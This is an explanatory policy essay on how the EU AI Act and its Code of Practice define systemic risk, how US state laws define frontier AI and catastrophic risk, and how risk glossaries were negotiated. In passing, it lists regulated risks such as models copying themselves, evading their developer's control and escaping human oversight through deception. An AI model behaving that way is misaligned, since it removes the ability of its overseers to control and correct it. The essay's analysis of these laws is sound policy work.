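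The European Commission's page on *Recital 110*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, lists examples of systemic risk. They include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harm to democratic processes and to "public and economic security". The page also lists dangers that "international approaches" had already identified, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, disinformation, and "harmful bias and discrimination". The list ends with a chain reaction that could affect an entire city or community. The Act therefore includes the cascade sense only as one example of systemic risk.

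### Two readings

On the narrow reading, a risk is systemic only if it stems from the model's high-impact capabilities. On the wide reading, once the Act has classified a model as powerful, the model's large reach and its effects on people's rights are enough to make a risk systemic.

Suppose that recruitment products built on an older, weaker model handle 20,000 applications from women a year, and that bias in the model causes them to wrongly reject one in 100, or 200 a year. Products built on a leading model handle 20 million such applications a year and wrongly reject 200,000 at the same rate. The leading model's bias is a systemic risk under the wide reading because of the model's reach, but not under the narrow reading, because the weaker model has the same bias.

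The grammar of Article 3(65) favours the narrow reading. The "or" separates two ways a risk can affect the market, and in both cases the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Anyone who thinks reach is enough has to explain what "specific to" adds. EU courts use recitals to interpret articles but not to override them, so the mention of discrimination in Recital 110 cannot by itself remove that requirement.

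The way the Act classifies models favours the wide reading. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* gives two alternative grounds for putting a model in the systemic-risk class: high-impact capabilities, or a reach wide enough to affect the EU market significantly. If the Commission classified a model of modest ability on reach alone, its maker would have a duty to assess systemic risks, but on the narrow reading the model would have no high-impact capabilities for those risks to be specific to. Legislators are unlikely to have intended that. However, the recital also states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", which supports the narrow reading.

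On a third reading, a risk counts as specific to high capabilities if those capabilities make it substantially worse. Recital 110 supports this reading, since it describes systemic risks as increasing with both capabilities and reach. CDT cites research which found that larger language models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against people who use it. If so, at least one form of discrimination grows with capability and might count even on a fairly narrow reading. The evidence concerns only one dialect, however, and other biases may shrink or stay the same as models improve.

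### Four versions of the list

The Commission's AI Office chose independent experts to chair the drafting. Three working groups wrote the parts on systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the one on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical measures, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, the one on governance. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so he led work on two documents that use "systemic risk" in different senses. For the Code, he and his colleagues had to use the Act's definition.

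According to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General Purpose AI*, the first draft, of November 2024, listed six types of systemic risk: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, the automated use of models for AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Akin's *EU AI Act in Action* calls the last item "illegal" discrimination, which would leave out unfair treatment that no law forbids. Companies that signed would have had to base their risk assessments on this list, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*.

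The second draft followed on 19 December 2024 (European Commission, *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*). In it, the chairs warned that they had had little time to deal with comments on the first draft and that significant changes were likely (European Commission, *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2024). The largest change to the list came in March 2025, when the third draft cut the compulsory list to four risks (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The final text came out on 10 July 2025 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #26*, 2025), about ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

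| Version | Mandatory | Additional or optional | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six types of risk | Possible others, such as risks to public health | One of the six |
| Second draft, December 2024 | A main list that included "loss of human oversight" | "Additional risks for consideration" | Higher than in the third draft, according to critics who called that draft a downgrade |
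| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Other risks, if foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | An example on the second list |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four, and a process for identifying others | No optional list; companies must draw on a set of examples when looking for other risks | One of those examples |

In notes to the third draft, the chairs said they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, which is the narrow reading. They called some of the removed risks serious but thought other laws dealt with them better, including the DSA, the EU's data protection law (GDPR), its Digital Markets Act (DMA), and the AI Act's own rules for AI systems. They also wanted the process to remain "practical and feasible" for companies. They kept the longer list of other risks so that the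 Code would not lock in too small a set while so much was uncertain.

The chairs received 427 submissions before drafting began, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The notes often attribute a change to "stakeholder feedback" without identifying who gave it, so a reader cannot tell whether the chairs shortened the list mainly because of comments from AI companies, comments from academics or their own view of the law.

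### The objections

The people who had negotiated the Act objected in March 2025, in a cross-party letter to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president. They included the European Parliament's lead negotiators and a representative of Spain's presidency of the Council, which represents the member states' governments. They wrote that they had never meant the assessment of risks to rights and democracy to be voluntary. They argued that the drafters had confused which companies have duties with which risks those companies must assess. A model's capabilities help determine which companies have duties, but in the negotiators' view those companies must then assess every kind of systemic risk, much as platforms above the DSA's size threshold must assess all four of its risk categories. They added that a voluntary code cannot rewrite an essential part of a law.

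The comparison with the DSA is helpful, but that law has no equivalent of "specific to the high-impact capabilities". The letter is also limited evidence of what the Act means, because its signatories wrote it after the law had passed and could not speak for everyone who voted for it. "Voluntary" was slightly too strong, because companies following the third draft had to select any other systemic risk they could reasonably foresee, provided it was specific to high-impact capabilities. The problem was that the companies themselves would decide whether a risk met that condition.

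CDT argued that the other laws the chairs mentioned leave gaps. Most of the AI Act's protections for rights apply to AI systems, such as a finished recruitment product, and not to the models they are built on. The product's maker must manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by giving users technical information. If the bias comes from the underlying model, the product's maker may be unable to remove it, and the Code doesn't oblige the model's maker to tell it much about the training data. The GDPR covers personal data, but regulators decide case by case whether it applies to a given model. The DSA's duties depend on running a very large platform, and the DMA, which covers designated "gatekeeper" companies, doesn't require them to assess risks to rights.

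This seems the strongest objection, because it does not depend on how anyone reads Article 3(65). A woman rejected by a biased product could sue the employer, but winning would not correct the model or the other 499 products built on it. However, the third draft listed environmental risks among those for potential consideration, so CDT was wrong to complain that it omitted them altogether.

Sixteen organisations and individuals, among them Article 19 and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, signed a joint protest titled *Civil society's urgent warning* (5Rights Foundation, Ada Lovelace Institute and others, 2025). They objected that the draft also moved child sexual abuse material and sexual images made without consent to the weaker list. They pointed out that independent assessors would examine only the risks a company had selected, so the assessors would not alert a company that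 had overlooked bias. They quoted a defence of the draft, that it made compliance "as easy as possible" by building on companies' existing safety frameworks, and replied that nearly all of those frameworks fail to deal meaningfully with human rights. They feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to shorten the Code so that more companies would sign it, though their letter offers no direct evidence of this.

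Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had already criticised the list on different grounds. In *EU AI Act* (2024), it complained that the first draft, which still included discrimination, gave too much space to remote and speculative dangers. It described loss of control as "without a clear definition or threat model", and noted that automated AI research is not itself a harm, though it might contribute to one. Its main worry was accidental harm from software that companies deploy too early and too widely. Its example was the worldwide computer outage in 2024 caused by a failure at the security firm CrowdStrike, which is close to systemic risk in the cascade sense.

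Hugging Face has an interest here, since many of its users are small developers who would struggle to run expensive tests for rare catastrophes. In December 2024 it judged AI's contribution to CBRN risks to be remote, but models have become much more capable since then. Its point about method is stronger. Large AI companies had already written safety plans around several of the listed risks, so a list based on those plans would favour the dangers that a few companies had chosen to study. In March 2025, Hugging Face was still worried about risks that the drafters had defined without an established scientific consensus.

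### The case for a short list

One argument for the narrow list is that a company should answer for what it controls. A company that makes a model decides what goes into the training data and whether the model will explain how to grow a dangerous virus, but not how an employer uses it to rank job applicants. But according to the joint protest, risks to rights also depend on how the company trains and adjusts its model. This is persuasive for discrimination, because a tester can give a model the same CV under a man's name and a woman's and compare the results before anyone builds a product. It is less persuasive for harm to democratic processes, which depends heavily on the country, the election and the people using the model.

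A second argument is about evidence. Companies can test whether a model finds software vulnerabilities, but they have no comparable test for whether it weakens democracy. The chairs used similar reasoning when they stopped asking companies to forecast harmful outcomes and asked them to forecast dangerous capabilities instead. Stakeholders had told them that outcomes such as "widespread economic damage" are harder to predict. But if evidence were the only criterion, there would be a stronger case for listing discrimination than loss of control. The final Code also applies the precautionary principle, under which companies should consider some risks even when there is not yet enough data to assess them fully.

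A better justification for making only four risks compulsory is that companies must be able to carry out the duties. The final text of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to develop scenarios for each systemic risk it identifies, test the model, estimate the risk and keep monitoring it after release. It suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. One team carrying out a single evaluation for each of the four specified risks in turn would need 80 working days. Adding the dozen or so other examples in the Code would bring the total to about 320, which is more than a year. A large company can run several teams at once, but a small one may not be able to. A company with 16 compulsory risks might also test all of them superficially.

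This justifies a short list, but not necessarily these four risks. All four have some basis in the dangers that Recital 110 attributes to international approaches, although harmful manipulation only roughly matches disinformation. The same passage also mentions discrimination. The chairs treated discrimination differently mainly because it is not specific to high-impact capabilities, but a strict version of that test could exclude some of the four as well. For example, once last year's models can help with a large cyberattack, the danger is no longer confined to the newest models. The Code still requires every signatory to assess cyber offence, while discrimination must pass the test separately for each model.

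### What the final text requires for fundamental rights

The final Code restored some of what the critics wanted. Samwald and colleagues require every company to treat the four specified risks as systemic and to look for other systemic risks among five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives risks to fundamental rights as an example of systemic risk. This matches one of the five types, but it could lead a reader to think that companies must assess every such risk in full.

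The company that makes the model underlying the biased recruitment products has to list risks that could stem from the model and be systemic. It "will draw upon" examples that include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. It also has to take into account what it knows about the model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel. It therefore cannot simply ignore discrimination, as a company might have done if the list were purely optional.

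The company then analyses each risk on its list. A systemic risk has three "essential characteristics", which follow Article 3(65): it is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale across the value chain. Six further characteristics contribute to a risk being systemic, including the speed of the harm, whether it cascades, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether the risk grows with a model's capabilities. Since this last characteristic is separate from the requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, "specific to" presumably means more than that the risk is worse in more capable models, which counts against the third reading. The company also considers possible sources of risk, including "discriminatory bias" and, new in the final version, capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious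 infringement of fundamental rights".

If the company concludes that the bias is a systemic risk, it must treat it much as it would treat the risk of biological weapons. It must develop scenarios, evaluate the model and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must reduce the risk and assess it again. It must also find qualified outside evaluators, unless none are available or the model is similar to one it already considers safe. If the company concludes that the bias is not systemic, none of these steps are required. It must still record its key decisions and show the record to the AI Office on request, so it needs a reason for its conclusion that it is prepared to defend.

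Two other parts of the Code address rights. Harmful manipulation, one of the four specified risks, includes exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics, such as age or disability. A chatbot that used personalised deception to get large numbers of elderly people to hand over their savings could therefore fall under the compulsory list, though one that merely gave them worse advice would not. Companies must also report serious incidents, which under the Act include breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, but they report only after a breach that an assessment might have prevented.

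The call-centre workers are in much the same position as the rejected applicants. The third draft listed "financial system stability" as an example, a phrase from the cascade sense of systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues replaced it with "economic security", which suits job losses better, and added public mental health and the concentration of power, but they did not name job losses. A company has to consider economic security, but it can still decide that job losses fail the first essential characteristic because older models cause them too.

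The Code does not settle what "specific to" means. Where its list of risks is unclear, it tells companies to interpret the list in good faith in light of the definition in Article 3(65), which is the text in dispute. It also states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A company could therefore follow every step, decide that bias is not systemic, and later find that a court reads the Act differently.

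### What could decide the question

Most of the leading AI companies have signed the Code. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code could hold back innovation in Europe. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate their compliance in some other way.

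The dispute over the definition was still open in 2026. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the Commission's guidelines up to July 2026, on subjects such as prohibited practices and the duties of model providers, and none is specifically about the meaning of systemic risk. Outsiders can't easily tell how companies have applied the test. Signatories have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. If a company has decided that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, the AI Office may know why without the public knowing.

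New Commission guidelines would be the quickest way to clarify the definition, though they would not bind the courts. Companies must interpret the Code in line with the AI Office's guidance, so a few paragraphs on "specific to" could change what they have to assess without any redrafting. A revised Code could move discrimination back to the compulsory list. In the third draft, the chairs recommended reviewing the Code every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027. But a new version would apply only to companies that agreed to it, and it would still rely on the definition in Article 3(65). Only the EU's legislators can rewrite that article, although the Commission can change the computing threshold on its own authority.

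A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice would carry the most weight. Such a case might arise if the Commission fined a company for failing to assess bias in its model, and the company argued that it had followed the Code and found that the bias was not systemic. The judges would then have to decide whether "specific to" means that only the most advanced models pose the risk, that those models' capabilities make the risk substantially worse, or that a model with those capabilities poses the risk. The third reading would give the legislators who wrote to Virkkunen nearly everything they asked for. Under the first, the women rejected by the recruitment products would have to rely on the laws whose gaps CDT described.

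## What "frontier AI" means, and which risks it leaves out

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act do even less than the Code for women rejected by biased recruitment products. Companies that sign the Code must at least consider whether discrimination is a systemic risk of their models. The two state laws cover "frontier" models and require companies to assess only catastrophic risks, which the laws define by deaths, serious injuries and property damage.

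Governments and AI companies mostly agree that the most advanced models need their own category, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a comparison of legal definitions. They disagree about what to call it and where it begins. The AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", while President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which his successor revoked, used "dual-use foundation models". Many researchers and AI companies say "frontier AI". *Concepts in advanced AI governance* notes that people often use this term interchangeably with "generative AI". However, a small program that writes poems is generative but far from the frontier.

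### Four ways to draw the line

The first way to define frontier AI is by how dangerous a model could be. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define it as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples are helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out unprecedented cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. They say "could" because they want developers to take precautions before anyone knows what a model can do.

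This definition leaves out specialised models, even dangerous ones. Researchers asked a drug-discovery system to look for poisons, and it identified over 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues would regulate such systems with more targeted rules. They also admit that their definition is too imprecise for a regulator, who would have to judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules applied to it.

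Some of the paper's 24 authors preferred a second approach, which compares a model with other models. Anderljung and colleagues quote one such definition, which covers models that roughly match or exceed the most capable existing ones and differ from them in scale, design or abilities. This is closer to what most people would understand by "frontier", and applying it doesn't require predicting a catastrophe. But a model stops counting as frontier AI when competitors overtake it, even though its abilities haven't changed.

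The third way is to count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, known as training compute. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both set the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The European Commission can classify a model below the EU threshold as having systemic risk, but under the two state laws a model below the threshold is never a frontier model.

Compute is popular with lawmakers because a company can calculate it before training starts and outsiders can check it. Anderljung and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 10²⁶ operations would cost about $100 million or more, so a company that can pay for that much computing can probably also afford to comply. The weakness of compute, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains, is that it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

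The first proxy also gets worse over time. For example, if better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations next year, below the American threshold. In about three and a half years, the developer could do it with less than 10²⁵, below the European threshold too.

California's legislators tried to deal with this in SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. An early version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. After critics objected that the bill would stifle innovation, the legislators removed that test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The early version would have covered more models as training became more efficient, whereas the final version would have covered fewer as computing became cheaper.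 SB 53 has neither test, but it requires a state department to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

The fourth criterion is the developer's size. Both state laws reserve their heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Revenue indicates which developers can afford to comply, but low revenue doesn't make a developer's models any safer.

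### One model, different answers

Suppose a company with $200 million in annual revenue trains a general-purpose model using 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Rival models score higher on most tests, but this one is unusually good at chemistry and could help a non-expert make a nerve agent. Employers also use it to rank job applicants, and its rankings are biased against women.

| Definition | Where the line falls | This model |
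|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability (Anderljung and colleagues) | Could pose a severe risk to public safety | Inside |
| Relative capability | Roughly matches or exceeds the best existing models | Outside |
| EU AI Act, compute presumption | More than 10²⁵ operations | Inside |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | Outside |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue over $500 million | Outside |

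If the company kept training until the total reached 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, the model would become a frontier model in both states. The company would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses. It still wouldn't have to publish a safety framework or summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, because its revenue would be too low.

The total includes later training as well as the original run. This deals with a loophole that Anderljung and colleagues identified, in which one developer releases a model just below the threshold and another trains it further. If a second company downloaded the model in the example and added 6 × 10²⁵ operations, its version would total 1.1 × 10²⁶ and count as a frontier model.

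The definition in the first version of New York's RAISE Act combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also covered models made by knowledge distillation, as the National Law Review explains. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and the smaller model can have much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. The governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended definition uses only compute, as California's does. That makes it easier for companies to follow both laws, but a distilled model that could help make a nerve agent may now fall outside both.

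### How "frontier" came to mean catastrophe

The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park made "frontier AI" a term of international politics. The British government announced that it would seek "a global consensus on the risks of Frontier AI", and the summit's scope tied those risks to misuse and loss of control. The participating governments' Bletchley Declaration also mentioned fairness and privacy, but as concerns about AI in general, so a problem such as biased hiring was outside the summit's main subject.

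Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who took part in the summit, complained beforehand that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda" (Nerlich 2023, *Frontier AI*). The industry did help to shape the idea. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with academics and think-tank researchers. But the paper calls for government enforcement and considers requiring licences, which an industry trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to propose. It also acknowledges that licences could concentrate power in the companies that hold them, and that regulators who depend on the industry's expertise may come to favour it.

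SB 53 turned this focus on catastrophe into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on frontier AI safety. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to harm that meets three conditions:

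- The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property.
- It arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

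The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act, has the same three conditions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two laws share the definition. That definition has counterparts to three of Anderljung and colleagues' four examples of dangerous capabilities. It has none for the fourth, tailored disinformation, although the EU's Code includes harmful manipulation among its four specified risks.

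Discrimination meets none of the three conditions. If recruitment products built on a frontier model wrongly rejected 200,000 women in a year, there would be no deaths, no property damage and no single incident, and the model would have done none of the things on the list. Surveillance is left out for similar reasons. A police force could use a frontier model to identify everyone at a protest, and neither law would require the developer to assess that risk. Both laws also exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

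The definition even leaves out some large-scale physical injuries. The painkiller chatbot described earlier injures about 60 people a year, which is above the threshold of 50, but in separate incidents. The hospital dosing system could injure 10,000 patients with one bad update, which would meet the first two conditions. It would probably fail the third, because an accidental overdose is neither murder nor assault and the system has not evaded anyone's control. California's legislators listed "malfunctions" in their findings as a source of catastrophic risk, but an ordinary malfunction doesn't seem to meet the definition.

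SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that anyone can already get in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A company can therefore cite a chemistry textbook to show that its chatbot adds no risk, but it can't cite a rival's chatbot. Under the International AI Safety Report's measure of marginal risk, it could cite both, so a model could have a marginal risk close to zero and still create a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

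The legislators said they drew the line there to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies "behind the frontier". They also acknowledged that less advanced models may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future, in which case the state might need another law. This concession covers only catastrophic risk, so it would not bring discrimination or surveillance into the definition.

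### Whether other laws cover the rest

Supporters of frontier laws reply that no single law has to cover everything. Anderljung and colleagues describe frontier regulation as one part of a wider set of policies and say that governments should urgently address the risks of current AI systems too. They would apply the strictest rules only to a few expensive projects. Requiring outside experts to test a model before release makes sense if the model might help design a virus, but the same requirement could ruin a small firm that makes software for sorting CVs.

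Williams and Winters argue for laws aimed at specific harms, which supports this defence because a sexual deepfake or a biased decision system need not involve a frontier model. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) reports that some states were considering bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. An American employer who refuses to hire women because of their sex also breaks existing employment law, whether the decision came from a manager or a model.

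This is a good defence of a narrow law only where the other laws exist and apply to the right company. A bill that a state is still considering doesn't protect anyone yet. Employment law applies mainly to the employer rather than the company that made the model, which is the gap CDT found in Europe. SB 53 could have narrowed this gap by requiring developers to publish bias test results alongside their assessments of catastrophic risk. That would have broadened the law, but the requirement would have applied only to companies that already test their models and publish reports.

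Other critics think catastrophe is the wrong priority. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* calls existing harms such as wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography "the real threat" from AI. Frontier laws miss wrongful arrests, for example, because police often rely on software built only to match faces. Such specialised software would fall outside every definition in the table, even if the thresholds were much lower. But the existence of these harms does not make a catastrophe unlikely, and a legislature can act on both.

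### The frontier as a metaphor

Some critics object to the word "frontier" itself. *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), an essay by Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier, traces "frontier AI" back to at least 2018 and compares AI companies to the settlers of the American West. They argue that calling the West a frontier gave settlers an excuse to take land and subjugate the people who already lived there, and that the word could excuse similar behaviour by AI companies.

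Sanders and Schneier's most specific comparison is with the California gold rush. Miners trespassed on public land, yet the authorities let them claim the gold they found and exploit the water. Sanders and Schneier see a parallel in companies that train models on copyrighted work without permission and hope the law won't catch up. They also describe Kenyan workers whom OpenAI paid little more than a dollar an hour to process training data that included graphic descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. In their view, a frontier seems to promise growth without harm because the harm falls on other people. They also fear that American exceptionalism, which they link to the country's frontier history, will encourage an arms race with China.

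These are serious harms, and none of them is a catastrophic risk under SB 53. It is harder to show that the word "frontier" contributes to them. Companies would have had the same financial reasons to use copyrighted books and cheap labour if everyone had called their products "large models". "Frontier" also has an older scientific sense, the edge of what people know, which has little to do with taking land. In California and New York, the word has had nearly the opposite effect from the one Sanders and Schneier feared, because a company whose model counts as "frontier" has more legal duties than its smaller competitors. The essay is more persuasive about overlooked harm, because a law that counts only mass casualties and billion-dollar losses leaves out what a worker suffers by reading descriptions of abuse all day.

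People who use the term can also reply that they need a name for a changing group of models. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says "frontier AI" is very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given time. A list of products would go out of date within months, and "advanced AI" doesn't specify how advanced. But the post also warns against focusing only on these models, because less advanced ones could also be dangerous and are available to more people.

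The need for a name doesn't settle which models a law should cover. A panel could use "frontier AI" to mean the most capable models of the day, describe dangerous capabilities separately, and state whether each risk comes from the most capable models, models with dangerous capabilities, or both. It would then describe the model in the table as behind the frontier, dangerous in chemistry and biased in recruitment.

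### Where severe harm comes from

Much of this dispute depends on the factual question of whether severe harm comes mostly from the most capable models or from weaker but widely used ones. The answer could differ depending on whether harm is measured per use or in total. Suppose people have 100 million conversations a month with the leading models, and one in a million leads to a severe injury. They have two billion with weaker models, and one in ten million leads to such an injury. The leading models then cause 100 severe injuries a month and the weaker ones cause 200. Each conversation with a leading model is ten times as dangerous, but a law that covered only the leading models would miss two-thirds of the injuries.

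A small chance of catastrophe could reverse this result. If the leading models had a one in 1,000 chance each month of causing an accident that severely injured 500,000 people, that would add an expected 500 severe injuries a month. As with the dosing system, incident records might not reveal this danger for years. The records could still show where the more frequent harms come from, which would help decide whether a threshold of 10²⁶ operations leaves too much out.

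The state laws will produce only part of this evidence. Developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The first public summaries are due from January 2027 in California and from January 2028 in New York. But California only encourages developers to report incidents involving less advanced foundation models, and a biased rejection is not a critical safety incident in either state. The official figures could therefore show nearly all serious incidents coming from frontier models even if weaker ones caused more. A fair comparison would need reports on both groups that include harms such as discrimination, each model's capabilities at the time, and an estimate of how many people used it.

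## How shared glossaries were negotiated

Experts need shared terms to compare findings from different fields, so panels often begin by writing a glossary. Risk analysts tried this decades before AI panels did, and their first attempt failed.

### The risk analysts who gave up

When the Society for Risk Analysis was new, it formed a committee to agree on definitions for a field that drew on many disciplines. *The Definition of Risk and Associated Terminology for Risk Analysis* (Gratt, 1989) reports that the members expected to agree on common terms easily. After about two years they still had no consensus on "risk", "hazard", "risk analysis" or "risk assessment", so they stopped looking for official definitions and began to collect the ones people used, starting with "risk". Kaplan recalled that the whole effort took four years, and that the committee's final report suggested it might be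 better not to define risk at all and to let authors define it in their own way, as long as they explained their definitions clearly.

Kaplan said that many of the society's members used "risk" to mean a dose-response curve, which shows what share of laboratory animals fall ill at each dose of a substance. He argued that this was a special case of the triplet he had devised with Garrick, with illness as the scenario and the share of sick animals as its frequency. That may be right, but a toxicologist can do her work with the curve alone, so she has little reason to change her vocabulary. The wider definition mainly helps people who have to compare the risk from her chemical with the risk from a bridge or a reactor.

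The society tried again in 2014, with a committee of 11 led by the risk researcher Terje Aven. Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018), in *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*, concluded from the earlier attempts that agreement on one unified set of definitions "is not realistic". They planned to finish within about a year, including a period for members' comments. They made the task easier by allowing several definitions of the same word and by separating what a concept means from how people measure it.

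The glossary gives seven definitions of risk. One is the potential for "unwanted, negative consequences" of an event, and another is deviation from a reference value, together with the uncertainties involved. If a hospital plans for five chatbot injuries a month, the possibility of only two is part of the risk under the deviation definition, but not under the one based on negative consequences. A separate list of ways to describe risk includes the combination of probability and severity, the triplets and the expected loss. Aven and colleagues warn that none of these is risk itself. An engineer and a sociologist could therefore agree that risk involves uncertainty about something people value, while still measuring it differently.

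The committee accepted only definitions that its members found logical and precise enough. Even so, its definition of harm, "physical or psychological injury or damage", can be read in two ways. The glossary defines damage as the "loss of something desirable". If "physical or psychological" applies only to "injury", a woman rejected by a biased hiring model has been harmed simply by losing the job. If it also applies to "damage", she may have to show that the rejection affected her health. The glossary gives seven definitions of risk, which the committee's predecessors had disagreed about, but only one of harm, although lawyers, engineers and ethicists differ most on that word.

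### One definition for the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, had a greater need for a single definition. It divides its work among three groups, which cover the physical climate, the effects of climate change and adaptation to them, and cutting emissions. Readers expect the three volumes to fit together. *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that the groups had not used "risk" consistently. Its 20 named contributors came from the IPCC's leadership, authors and technical staff. The paper explains a definition of risk as "the potential for adverse consequences for human or ecological systems", followed by a phrase recognising that people have different values and objectives.

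The first difficulty was whether risk could include good outcomes. People in finance often treat risk as neutral, since an investment can do better or worse than expected. The IPCC definition covers only bad outcomes, which Reisinger and colleagues call "a definitional choice", without claiming that the financial usage is wrong. IPCC authors should call a possible benefit an "opportunity". They must also check how each study they cite uses the word "risk", and warn readers in fields such as finance that the IPCC uses it differently.

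Physical scientists who study how climate change affects extreme weather sometimes use "risk" to mean just the probability of an event. Under the IPCC definition, an author who knows only that floods will become more frequent can't call this a change in "flood risk", because the flood plain may be uninhabited. "Hazard" was also unsuitable because it implies harmful consequences. The physical scientists therefore developed the term "climatic impact driver" for a climate event or trend whose effects may be harmful or beneficial. This allowed them to describe their findings without judging who would be harmed.

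The groups also had to decide whether risk required numbers. Some disciplines use the word only when they can quantify every element. The IPCC definition does not require this, although authors must give some sense of how uncertain an outcome is. To keep the word from covering everything, Reisinger and colleagues note that leaving home always carries some potential for harm, but nobody would normally call it a risk that needs managing, except perhaps during a pandemic. Authors have to judge what counts as a risk, and two groups could still reach different answers.

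Unlike the old definitions, the new one covers harm from responses to climate change, such as a policy that fails or has bad side effects, as well as harm from climate change itself. Reisinger and colleagues describe harm from responses separately because the usual analysis of hazard, exposure and vulnerability often doesn't fit it. If a side effect is certain, authors should call it a "trade-off" rather than a risk. Likewise, if a ban on medical chatbots might lead to longer waits, an AI panel could count those waits as a risk of the response.

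The definition had already appeared in two IPCC special reports, but the guidance on how to apply it has less authority because the IPCC did not formally review it or endorse its recommendations. Reisinger and colleagues explain the reasons for the wording in more detail than most panels do, but they summarise the discussions without saying who held which position, and they wrote before the main reports came out. Their guidance is therefore good evidence of how several disciplines can reach a definition, but it doesn't show how consistently hundreds of authors then followed it.

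### How the EU's expert group lost its "red lines"

In both cases, most of the argument was about how to describe things. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI also had to decide whether to say that some things should never be done, and softer wording on that question meant a weaker recommendation.

The European Commission set up the group in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* by Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group. In slides for a European Parliament (2019) event, one member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, listed 23 of the 52 experts as coming from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only four were philosophers. The number of industry members depends on whether lobby associations count as industry. Klöver and Fanta, in *No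 red lines*, include them and count 26 industry representatives, so the slides presumably put three of those associations under another heading.

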